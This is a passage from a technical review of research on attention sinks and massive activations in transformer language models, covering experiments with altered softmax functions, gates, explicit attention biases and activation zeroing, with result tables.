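4. Because the softmax never gives an exact zero, some gradient always remains to push the logits further apart. The outliers keep growing as training continues.

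Clark and colleagues had already described attention to BERT's separator as a no-op in 2019, which is the idea behind step 1. The new part was the route from a no-op to an extreme activation, and its last two steps are less secure than the first two. Suppose a head sees one sink and 99 other tokens with equal logits. The sink's logit must exceed theirs by about 9.2 to leave them 1% of the attention in total, and by about 11.5 to leave them 0.1%. Between those two points, the gradient of the sink's share $p$ with respect to its own logit, $p(1-p)$, falls from about 0.01 to 0.001. Step 4 therefore gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

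Normalization also limits how much a larger activation can raise its channel's input to the attention block. If 767 of BERT's 768 channels hold values of size 1, the RMSNorm formula turns a value of 10 in the remaining channel into 9.4, a value of 100 into 26.7 and a value of 1,000 into 27.7. Going from 100 to 1,000 barely raises that channel's input, though it shrinks the other channels' inputs about tenfold. The idle-head argument therefore explains why one value should be much larger than its neighbours better than it explains values in the thousands. Chen and colleagues' 2026 account also involves training, but it relies on the gradients that collect at a sink.

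### Letting a head output nothing

If outliers grow because the softmax cannot reach zero, then a model whose attention can reach zero should have smaller ones. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models from scratch with two alternative designs. The clipped softmax stretches the attention shares slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

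With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.025$, every attention share below about 2.4% becomes exactly zero. The BERT models were trained on texts of 128 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token about 0.8%. Such a head would output nothing and would not need a sink. A clipped share also passes back no gradient, which removes the pressure in step 4.

Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

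$$o'_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G(x_t)\big)\, o_t$$

Here $G$ is a very small network that takes the layer's input $x_t$ at token $t$ and learns when to let each head's output through.

They trained BERT-base, the causal language model OPT at 125 million parameters, and a small vision transformer (ViT). The table gives two measures of outliers: the largest activation in a layer's output, and kurtosis, which rises when a few values lie far from the rest. BERT and OPT are scored by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the correct token, so lower is better. ViT is scored by the percentage of images it classifies correctly.

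| Model | Attention | Score | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Score at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 1,777 | 21.18 |
| | Gated | 15.50 | 35.8 | 59 | 16.25 |
| OPT, extra weight decay | Standard | 15.96 | 87.7 | 2,080 | 39.46 |
| | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,727 | 37.22 |
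| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
| ViT | Standard | 80.75 | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24 |
| | Clipped | 80.24 | 69.3 | 25.6 | 78.71 |
| | Gated | 80.32 | 88.4 | 27.9 | 78.90 |
| ViT, extra LayerNorm | Standard | 80.98 | 81.1 | 24.5 | 79.62 |
| | Clipped | 80.79 | 75.6 | 28.1 | 79.00 |
| | Gated | 81.01 | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82 |

The BERT results give the clearest support. As $\gamma$ went from −0.005 to −0.015, the largest activation fell from 407 to 39. Clipping only at the top of the range, with $\zeta = 1.03$, left it at 741. The exact zeros therefore caused the reduction, as predicted.

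The paper's summary of results overstates the effect of the new designs on OPT and ViT because it compares the standard models with versions that also had a second change. In OPT, this was weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, on the learned scales in LayerNorm. In ViT, it was an extra LayerNorm near the input. The extra LayerNorm alone reduced ViT's largest activation from 359 to 81, and adding either design to it made little further difference. Either design alone had about the same effect as the extra LayerNorm, so idle heads are not the only thing that controls the size of ViT's outliers.

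The gate reduced OPT's largest activation about tenfold with or without the extra weight decay. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, it cut the largest activation from 428 to 67 while perplexity hardly changed (12.13 against 12.21). Clipping reduced OPT's largest activation only modestly and raised the kurtosis more than ninefold, which Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain. This failure matters because OPT was the only causal language model in the study, and clipping tests the claim about exact zeros more directly than a gate does.

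These training results show that the design of attention affects how extreme a model's activations become, but they do not show that a given sink produces a given activation. The redesigned BERT models still had heads that did nothing for some tokens, so idle heads can exist without strong outliers. In one of several such experiments in 2024 and 2025, Gu and colleagues found that models trained without softmax normalization developed neither sinks nor massive activations.

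### Adding 1 to the softmax denominator

Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post from July of that year, accepted the diagnosis but rejected both remedies. He objected that clipping produces zero gradients and that gating adds millions of parameters. The second complaint does not fit the simplest gate, which adds 780 parameters per layer to BERT-base, or about 9,400 in total. His own proposal adds no parameters:

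$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The added 1 works like an extra token whose logit is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. If a head attends over 100 tokens and all their logits are −10, the ordinary softmax gives each token 1% of the attention. Under Miller's formula, the 100 tokens together get about 0.5%, and the head adds almost nothing. The ratios between the tokens' attention weights do not change, so a head with useful output works much as before.

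The formula addresses step 1 of the no-op argument but not step 4. A head can become idle by keeping all its logits low, so no token has to stand out, but its attention shares still never reach exactly zero. Miller wrote that he was 99.44% sure the formula would solve the outlier problem, but he ran no experiments and invited others to do so. Later work gave him only partial support. *Softpick* (2025) says the formula seems to prevent outlier activations only when combined with a custom optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and *From Attention to Activation* attributes those activations mainly to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

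### Dropping the first tokens

The work on quantization had concentrated on separators, punctuation and image patches. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) turned to the first tokens of a text while working on a different practical problem. A chatbot stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation the cache grows too large. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits its size, but when they tested Llama-2-13B this way on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping the latest 1,024, perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40.

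Xiao and colleagues explained the collapse that follows removal of the first tokens by the change in the softmax denominator. Removing a token that holds 80% of the attention makes every other token's share five times larger, which greatly changes the head's output. In Llama-2-7B, the first token often received more than half of all attention, even from the 4,096th token, except in the bottom two layers. They called the first tokens attention sinks and, like Bondarenko and colleagues, attributed them to the requirement that attention sum to one. They suggested that training favours the first tokens because all later tokens can attend to them.

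The size of the damage differed between models:

| Model | No first tokens | First token kept | First four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues found that keeping only the first token in the attention cache was enough to keep every model they tested stable on long text, except Llama-2-7B, which needed more. They attributed the exception to the lack of a consistent first token in training. Llama-2's developers added a start marker before they cut the training text into pieces, so most pieces began with an arbitrary token.

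Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether their meaning mattered. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was then 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words, which suggests that the tokens' position matters rather than their meaning. However, the test cannot separate the sink from a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues later found massive activations at the first token in LLaMA2-7B whatever the text, so a line break there probably has one too. Xiao and colleagues did not measure activations in the hidden state.

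"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" (2023) shows that training can make a token that carries no text serve as the attention sink. The experiment used models of 160 million parameters trained from scratch, one of them with an extra learned token at the start of every training text. That model reached a perplexity of 18.01 with only the extra token and recent text in its cache, while the standard model needed the first two tokens of the text, along with recent text, to reach 18.05. Attention concentrated on the extra token in all layers, and accuracy on seven language tasks stayed about the same. A model trained with two extra tokens came to depend on both, and its perplexity was 25.73 when the cache held only one.

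A third model used Miller's formula, which Xiao and colleagues treated as a sink token with a zero key and a zero value. This model still relied on other initial tokens, as its perplexity fell from 19.90 with one cached initial token to 18.01 with four. Giving this small model the option to attend to nothing did not by itself stop it from using real tokens as sinks.

### Zeroing outlier channels in BERT

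One experiment from this period did change extreme activations and look at attention. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) disabled channels 308 and 381 of BERT-base, two of the seven where Bondarenko and colleagues later found outliers. They set LayerNorm's learned scale and offset for these channels to zero in all 12 layers. Because BERT applies LayerNorm after adding each block's output, this held both channels at zero in the hidden state that each layer passed on. Accuracy on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another, fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels had no effect.

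They then compared attention maps from the 12 heads of layer 10 before and after the edit. The intact model's maps had vertical bars, which appear when nearly all tokens attend to the same one, and these bars disappeared after the edit. Because the maps came from a single pair of sentences, they also examined 1,500 text sequences in the unedited model. Tokens with larger values in the two channels tended to receive more attention, although the correlation was negative in some early and late layers. The correlation for random channels was about zero.

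Puccetti and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that training produces outliers because some tokens, such as separators, are very frequent. They tested this by training three smaller BERT models on differently prepared text. In the model trained on text with many frequent words replaced by rare ones, removing the most damaging outlier channel lowered MNLI accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. In a model trained on the original words with few separators, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. They cautioned that the altered text also made the model worse overall, which could account for part of the difference. The frequency and idle-head explanations are compatible, since a token that appears in nearly every text is a convenient place for heads to put unused attention.

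The zeroing experiment is evidence that BERT's attention pattern depends on the two channels, but it does not isolate the effect of the extreme values. The edit also removed the ordinary values that other tokens held in those channels, in every layer. Because BERT has no causal mask, a change at any token could also have indirectly altered the separator's key. In causal language models, neither Bondarenko and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues changed an extreme activation at a sink token and measured how much attention that token then received.

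## Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean (2024)

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote massive activations in two trained LLaMA2 models and measured how well the edited models predicted text. They did not report how much attention the sink tokens received after the edit. Their evidence about attention comes from comparing layers of unedited models and from small models that they trained with an added attention bias. They concluded from these results that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens that carry them.

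### Overwriting a few numbers in LLaMA2

Massive activations vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest in magnitude averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. By comparison, an activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the mean.

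Sun and colleagues ran each model up to the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), overwrote the massive values in that layer's output, and then ran the remaining layers as usual. This changed at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B (two channels at the first token and the same two at the first period or line break) and two in LLaMA2-13B. The residual stream carries the edit to every later layer.

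The table gives perplexity on encyclopedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), along with average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense tasks.

| Model | Massive values | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
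| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing left both models close to useless. Three of the five tasks offer two possible answers and the other two usually offer four, so random guessing would score about 40% on average. LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would produce a perplexity of 32,000. The infinite values for LLaMA2-7B probably come from numerical overflow. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the edit on that model in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText.

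As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance did not drop. This rules out the possibility that changing any four numbers would break the model, but zeroing median-sized activations alters the model's computation much less than zeroing massive ones. Suppose the first token in LLaMA2-7B holds its two massive values and 0.2 in each of its other 4,094 channels. RMSNorm turns each 0.2 into about 0.004, but without the massive values it turns each 0.2 into about 1, more than 200 times as much. Zeroing the two massive values therefore changes all of the next block's input from that token, whereas zeroing two ordinary values changes almost none of it. A closer control would move the massive values into two other channels, which would preserve the length of the hidden state. Without such a control, we can't tell whether the damage comes from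 losing these particular channels or from the sudden growth of all the others.

Setting massive activations to their mean leaves performance intact, so the small variation in their values carries no information that the models need. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to the bias in a linear layer, the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$.

They also suggest why such constants would appear at the first token and at periods. Every text has a first token, and all later tokens can attend to it. A period carries little meaning, so overwriting its hidden state loses little information. Massive activations may appear only after a few layers because attention first uses those layers to copy the token's meaning to other positions. These explanations are plausible, but none of the interventions tests them.

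### Attention before and after massive activations appear

Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B the opening of an exam question and averaged the attention logits over all heads in each layer. The massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, so the attention block of layer 3 is the first to receive them as input. From layer 3 onward, attention concentrated on the two tokens with massive activations, while the pattern in earlier layers was very different.

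The sinks after the first token are the most informative part of this comparison because position alone does not explain them. Xiao and colleagues had explained sinks by position, but LLaMA2-7B also has one at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 9. Given a copyright notice that included the year 2024, the model had them at the first word and at a token "2", and both tokens received much more attention than the rest in layer 10. The model does not produce massive activations at every number, so token identity alone does not explain where they appear either.

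The models also differ in where massive activations occur. LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have them only at the first token. Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have them at the first token, at punctuation marks, and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". In the models whose attention Sun and colleagues plotted, the sinks were at the same tokens as the massive activations.

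An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later measured this overlap in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. They counted a hidden-state value as an outlier if it was more than 1,000 times the average magnitude, and applied the same cutoff to the total attention each token received. More than 95% of the outlying hidden-state values were at tokens that also received outlying attention. They also found a possible mechanism by which massive activations attract this attention. In layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, entries 58 and 122 of the queries and keys aligned at tokens with massive activations, which raised their dot products.

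This is strong evidence that massive activations and sinks are linked, but it doesn't show that the massive values attract the attention. Layer 2 changes every channel of the first token, not just the two that become massive. Some other part of the same update could mark the token for attention, and the comparison between layers would look the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues credit the 2024 work with showing that the two phenomena occur at the same tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues, who did that work, make a broader claim on their project page, where they write that the emergence of massive activations "immediately leads to" the concentration of attention.

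### How sink tokens act as a bias

Splitting a head's output into a part from the sink tokens $C$ and a part from all other tokens shows what it would take for the sinks to act as a constant. Let $s_t$ be the total share of attention that token $t$ gives to the sinks:

$$s_t = \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj}, \qquad o_t = s_t\,\bar v_t + (1 - s_t)\,u_t$$

Here $\bar v_t$ is the attention-weighted average of the sinks' value vectors, and $u_t$ is the same kind of average for the other tokens. The sink part, $s_t \bar v_t$, is the implicit attention bias. It is the same for every token if neither $\bar v_t$ nor $s_t$ depends on $t$. With only one sink, $\bar v_t$ is that token's value vector, so it is the same for every later token. That vector also changes little from one text to another, because after normalization the attention block's input at the sink consists almost entirely of the massive channels.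 The share $s_t$ could still differ between tokens, and whether it does has to be measured.

Sun and colleagues measured the sink part in LLaMA2-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are "Summer" and the first period, and found it nearly identical for all the tokens. They then compared four other short texts at layers 3, 15 and 30, looking at the tokens that follow both sinks. Within each layer, the sink part was very similar across tokens and texts. They plotted the vectors but did not compute a similarity score, so the size of the remaining variation is unclear.

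An and colleagues doubt that "bias" is the right description. They found that the attention going to outlier tokens ranged from about 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. When $s_t$ rises from 0.20 to 0.95, the weight on all other tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.05, a factor of 16. The sinks' value vectors are short, so they contribute little to the head's output throughout this range, and the main effect is to shrink that output. After comparing five attention designs, An and colleagues concluded that outliers act as scaling factors that depend on the context. One of their designs multiplies the head's output by a learned number that depends on the input, much as Bondarenko and colleagues' gate does.

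The same head could do both. It adds a constant if $s_t$ is steady, and also scales its output if $s_t$ varies. One way to test the two descriptions against each other is to build a constant into the model by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. This should make massive activations unnecessary if the model lacks only a bias, but should not help if it needs a way to shrink the output.

### Giving each head its own key and value

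Sun and colleagues tested this by training small models. With an explicit attention bias, each head's learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ enter the weighted average like those of one more token:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} e^{z_{tj}}\, v_j + e^{z'_t}\, v'}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{z_{tj}} + e^{z'_t}}, \qquad z'_t = \frac{q_t \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The size of $z'_t$ depends on the query, so the contribution of $v'$ can vary from token to token. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the extra keys and values add 18,432 parameters to a model of about 124 million. Miller's formula is the special case in which $k'$ and $v'$ are both zero.

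Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned sink token at the start of every text, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, and one had explicit attention biases. All three reached the same validation score, 3.04. They call this perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would correspond to a perplexity of about 21. The standard model and the model with a sink token developed massive activations, but the model with explicit biases did not. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

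Comparing the sink token with the explicit bias helps explain what massive activations might be for. Both designs give every head something other than a real word to attend to. But the sink token has a hidden state, and each head has to compute its key and value from that state. For the key to stand out in many layers, something in the hidden state must stand out too, and a massive activation would do that. The explicit key and value are free parameters of each head, so they don't depend on any hidden state. On this reading, training produces massive activations because a standard transformer can only build a constant key from a token's hidden state.

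Three further designs failed to remove massive activations:

| Design | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Zero key and zero value (Miller's formula) | Adds 1 to the softmax denominator |
| Extra query and key entries | Adds a learned amount to each logit, depending on the two positions |
| Extra value only | Adds a fixed vector $v'$ to the head's output, outside the softmax |

Massive activations developed even when each head received an extra value, a constant to add, which counts against the simplest version of the bias explanation. This result fits An and colleagues' view better, because a vector outside the softmax doesn't let the head reduce the weight on other tokens. The failure of Miller's formula is harder to explain, because the formula does let the head reduce that weight. However, it fixes the extra logit at 0, so a head can use it only by pushing the logits of all the real tokens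 well below zero, whereas a learned $k'$ lets the head raise the extra logit instead.

The extra query and key entries could have drawn attention from every later token to the first position without relying on that position's hidden state. If massive activations served only to attract attention, this design should have made them unnecessary. Massive activations may also be needed to keep the sink's value vector short and constant, or training may not have found the easier solution. Each result comes from a small model, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing resources to test larger ones. Gu and colleagues later trained models with several variants of key and value biases.

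### Whether the explicit bias removed the sink

The explicit-bias model lost its massive activations but still had an attention sink, which moved from a real token to the added key $k'$. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues averaged the model's attention over 50 sentences of 30 tokens each and found that most of it went to $k'$, even in the first layer.

Whether this model has a sink depends on the definition. A sink rate that considers only the first token could be close to zero, because $k'$ has no position in the text. But the heads still placed most of their attention somewhere that carried no information about the text, which is the behaviour that Bondarenko and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues set out to explain. If that behaviour counts as a sink, strong sinks do not require massive activations.

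Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment also suggests why training produces massive activations. The standard model and the explicit-bias model both learned to concentrate attention, but only the standard model, which had to use a real token, developed massive activations. This suggests that the pressure to form a sink comes first during training and that massive activations are one way to satisfy it. In a trained LLaMA2-7B, the influence might still run the other way, with massive activations concentrating attention, as Sun and colleagues claim.

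Sun and colleagues also studied vision transformers, some of which include registers, extra learned tokens that stand for no part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, they found massive activations only in the third register. In the last layer, the token that summarizes the image gave most of its attention to that register. They replaced the hidden states of all registers, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on the ImageNet classification test changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes.

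"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" argues that registers work like explicit attention biases. The two are only partly similar, because a register is a token with a hidden state, like the sink token in GPT-2. The models with registers and the model with the sink token all kept their massive activations. Adding a token seems to give massive activations a new position to occur at, while explicit attention biases, which add a separate key and value to every head, can make them unnecessary.

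### What the collapse in performance shows about sinks

None of the zeroing experiments measured attention. The main results are perplexity and accuracy, and the attention measurements in the appendices come from unedited models or from the retrained GPT-2. The collapse after zeroing therefore shows that LLaMA2's performance depends on its massive activations, but it doesn't show whether zeroing them removed the attention sinks.

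The sinks may well have disappeared, in which case heads that normally do nothing would mix other tokens' values into every hidden state and make predictions worse. But the model could also have failed with its sinks in place. Removing the massive values greatly enlarges the first token's other channels after normalization, which could lengthen its value vector. Heads that still attended to the first token would then add a larger, unwanted vector to every later token. Perplexity would rise sharply in both cases.

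Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, came closer to isolating the first token by dividing up the hidden state differently. At the end of a forward pass, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token. Singular value decomposition ranks directions in the hidden state by how much this matrix amplifies them. Cancedda called the weakest 5% of directions "dark" because they hardly affect the scores directly. LLaMA2-13B has 5,120 channels, so 256 directions count as dark.

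In that model, one feed-forward block adds a very long vector to the start marker that precedes every text. This vector lies almost entirely in the dark directions and persists until other blocks cancel it in the last few layers. Cancedda numbers layers from zero, so the block in layer 3 produces the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in layer 4. The layers also match in LLaMA2-7B, allowing for the numbering. In LLaMA2-70B, the vector forms in two steps, the second in the layer where Sun and colleagues saw massive activations appear. Gu and colleagues treat the long vector and the massive activations as the same phenomenon.

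Cancedda then removed parts of the hidden state and measured the loss on 405 short texts. Removing the dark part of only the start marker's hidden state raised the loss sharply. A companion experiment left the start marker intact and swapped parts of all other tokens' hidden states between texts instead of removing them. There, preserving the dark directions made no special difference. The damage therefore came mainly from the start marker, a conclusion Sun and colleagues could not draw from their median-sized control. The two edits are not perfectly matched, however, because the first deletes a component and the second substitutes a realistic one, which Sun and colleagues found can do much less damage.

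Removing 25% of the directions after layer 12, but keeping the dark ones, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. When Cancedda removed dark directions after layer 3, the generated text often repeated itself, in one case printing the same year over and over. Cancedda considers this consistent with heads that copy too much from earlier tokens when they have no sink. The repetition is indirect evidence that attention changed, since Cancedda measured loss and looked at generated text but did not examine attention after the edit.

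Cancedda looked for additional sinks in LLaMA2-13B, where Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token. He selected tokens that received at least 1.8% of later tokens' attention on average with little variation, a much lower threshold than the 30% Gu and colleagues use. From about layer 13 onward, these tokens had an unusually large dark component. But the directions of their hidden states were almost unrelated to that of the start marker, and Cancedda could not determine whether the tokens were sinks. If they are sinks, they attract attention without massive activations.

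Later experiments measured attention directly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found no sinks in LLaMA3-8B after deleting the feed-forward output that creates its massive activations, while *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports only a partial drop in LLaMA-3.2-1B. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) reports that, with massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could restore the sink. If so, suppressing massive activations weakens a sink partly by changing what the first token adds to the others, not only by making its key draw less attention.

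### Zeroing in other models

Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations in only two models, both LLaMA2. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models that have massive activations. The results below are perplexities on WikiText, measured with a start marker before each text.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
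| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |

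In eight of the 17 models, zeroing did little or no harm on this test, though Gemma-3-1B's perplexity on books rose from 16.56 to 21.01. Six models collapsed as LLaMA2 had, and the other three got substantially worse. Model size does not explain the difference, and models from the same family, such as the three Gemma-3 models, behave differently. Replacing the activations with their mean barely changed perplexity in any of the models.

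The experiment edits only the layer where massive activations first appear, so it doesn't show that half of these models can work without them. Editing one layer works in LLaMA2-7B, where a single layer writes them at almost full size. But they build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, and in several steps in Falcon-2-11B, so later layers in these models could restore much of what the edit removes. Owen and colleagues noticed that models whose massive activations rise abruptly, stay flat and then fall abruptly tend to degrade most, but they called this pattern weak and pointed to Gemma-7B as an exception. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, where massive activations also develop in more than one stage, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that deleting a single stage had only part of the effect of deleting all of them. Checking whether massive activations returned after the edit would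 help distinguish models that work without them from models that rebuild them.

The results for Gemma-2-9B are another reason for caution. When Owen and colleagues left out the start marker, the model had no massive activations, and its perplexity rose from 6.38 to 122.60. Zeroing the massive activations with the marker in place raised perplexity only to 7.09. The marker evidently still helps this model after the massive activations are zeroed. It might still act as a sink, but the model may also perform badly without the marker because it never saw texts without one in training. Neither Owen and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured attention after zeroing.

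### Explicit biases in a larger model

Owen and colleagues also retrained models with the explicit key and value. In a GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens, the biases again made the largest activations much smaller, and the added key again drew a large share of the attention. But throughout training, the model scored lower than the standard version on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Sun and colleagues had compared their models only on how well they predicted text, so they would not have seen this lower score.

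The biases worked less well in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 100 billion tokens. Owen and colleagues compared them with two other changes. Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization step with a function that separately squeezes each channel into a limited range. Target Variance Rescaling repeatedly rescales the weights during training to limit their spread. Accuracy in the table is averaged over seven tasks.

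| LLaMA-1B | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% |
| Explicit bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% |
| Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% |
| Explicit bias and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% |

Owen and colleagues count the explicit bias as a failure because the largest activation did not shrink. But the median almost quadrupled, so going by the published figures, that activation would no longer qualify as massive under their definition, which requires a value at least 1,000 times the median. Still, the biases did not have the effect they had in GPT-2, where the extreme values themselves shrank.

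The attention patterns suggest a reason. In GPT-2, the added key attracted attention across the layers. In LLaMA-1B, it did so only from layer 3 to layer 6, and attention then returned to the start marker. If a model still uses a real token as its sink in most layers, whatever makes that token's key stand out is still useful. Both cases fit the idea that massive activations accompany sinks on real tokens and become unnecessary when the sink moves elsewhere, but two models that differ in size, design and training data are weak evidence for it.

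Dynamic Tanh separated massive activations from attention sinks most clearly. The largest activation fell to 47, below the threshold of 100, yet attention remained concentrated, though less strongly than in the standard model. With rescaling added, accuracy matched the standard model's and some concentration remained. Owen and colleagues judged concentration from maps of average attention logits, so the number of heads above a given sink threshold is unknown. Still, a language model of reasonable size formed sinks without massive activations. It also did so without normalization, which Sun and colleagues had suspected gives sink tokens their distinctive keys. The squeezed channels must therefore differ enough between the start marker and other tokens for the key matrices to distinguish them.

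## Training models with a different softmax or an added gate (2024–2025)

Most retraining experiments in 2024 and 2025 changed the model's attention instead of changing its normalization, as Owen and colleagues had done. Researchers gave attention heads a way to do nothing without using a sink, then checked whether massive activations still developed.

The causal mask prevents the first token from attending to later tokens, so their attention to it can contribute to its massive activations only through training. To test for this, an experimenter can train two models on the same data, one with the ordinary softmax and one with a different attention function, and compare the first token's hidden states. If only the softmax model develops massive activations, softmax attention must somehow lead training to produce them. The sink may be the cause, but changing the attention function also changes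 the gradients, the useful range of the logits and the size of each head's output.

### Attention weights that need not add up to one

Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models (10 layers of 8 heads, about 60 million parameters without the embeddings) on 5 billion tokens. In one of them, they replaced the softmax with independent sigmoids:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \sigma(z_{tj})\, v_j, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

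Each weight depends only on its own logit, so a head can raise one token's weight without lowering the others', and it can go idle by making all its logits negative. Because the weights no longer add up to one, Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum before computing the sink rate. A low rate therefore means that attention was spread out, not just weak.

| Weight before any division | Divided by the sum in the model | Sink rate | Validation loss |
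|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (standard softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU + 1 | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

ELU + 1 equals $e^x$ for negative logits and $x + 1$ for positive ones. The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the head divides by the sum, so comparing them isolates the effect of normalization better than comparing softmax with sigmoid. All four models also learned about equally well. This matters because Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge only after effective training, so a model might lack them simply because it had failed to learn.

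Massive activations were detected by dividing the length of the first token's hidden state by the mean length for the other tokens. They appeared only in models whose attention weights were nonnegative and added up to one, not in models with independent weights. The result held at one billion parameters, where sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and left no massive activations. The loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

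### A learned key that takes over the sink

Gu and colleagues also kept the softmax and gave each head something else to attend to. They extended the explicit-bias experiment of Sun, Chen and colleagues by testing the key and the value separately.

| Added to the model | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at the first real token | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18% | Yes |
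| Learned sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | Yes, at the sink token |
| Key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | No |
| Key only, with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | No |
| Value only | – | 17.53% | Yes |

The loss was 3.72 or 3.73 in every case. To do without massive activations, the model needs a place to put attention that does not depend on a token's hidden state. An explicit constant is not required, since a key with a value of zero adds no constant to the head's output.

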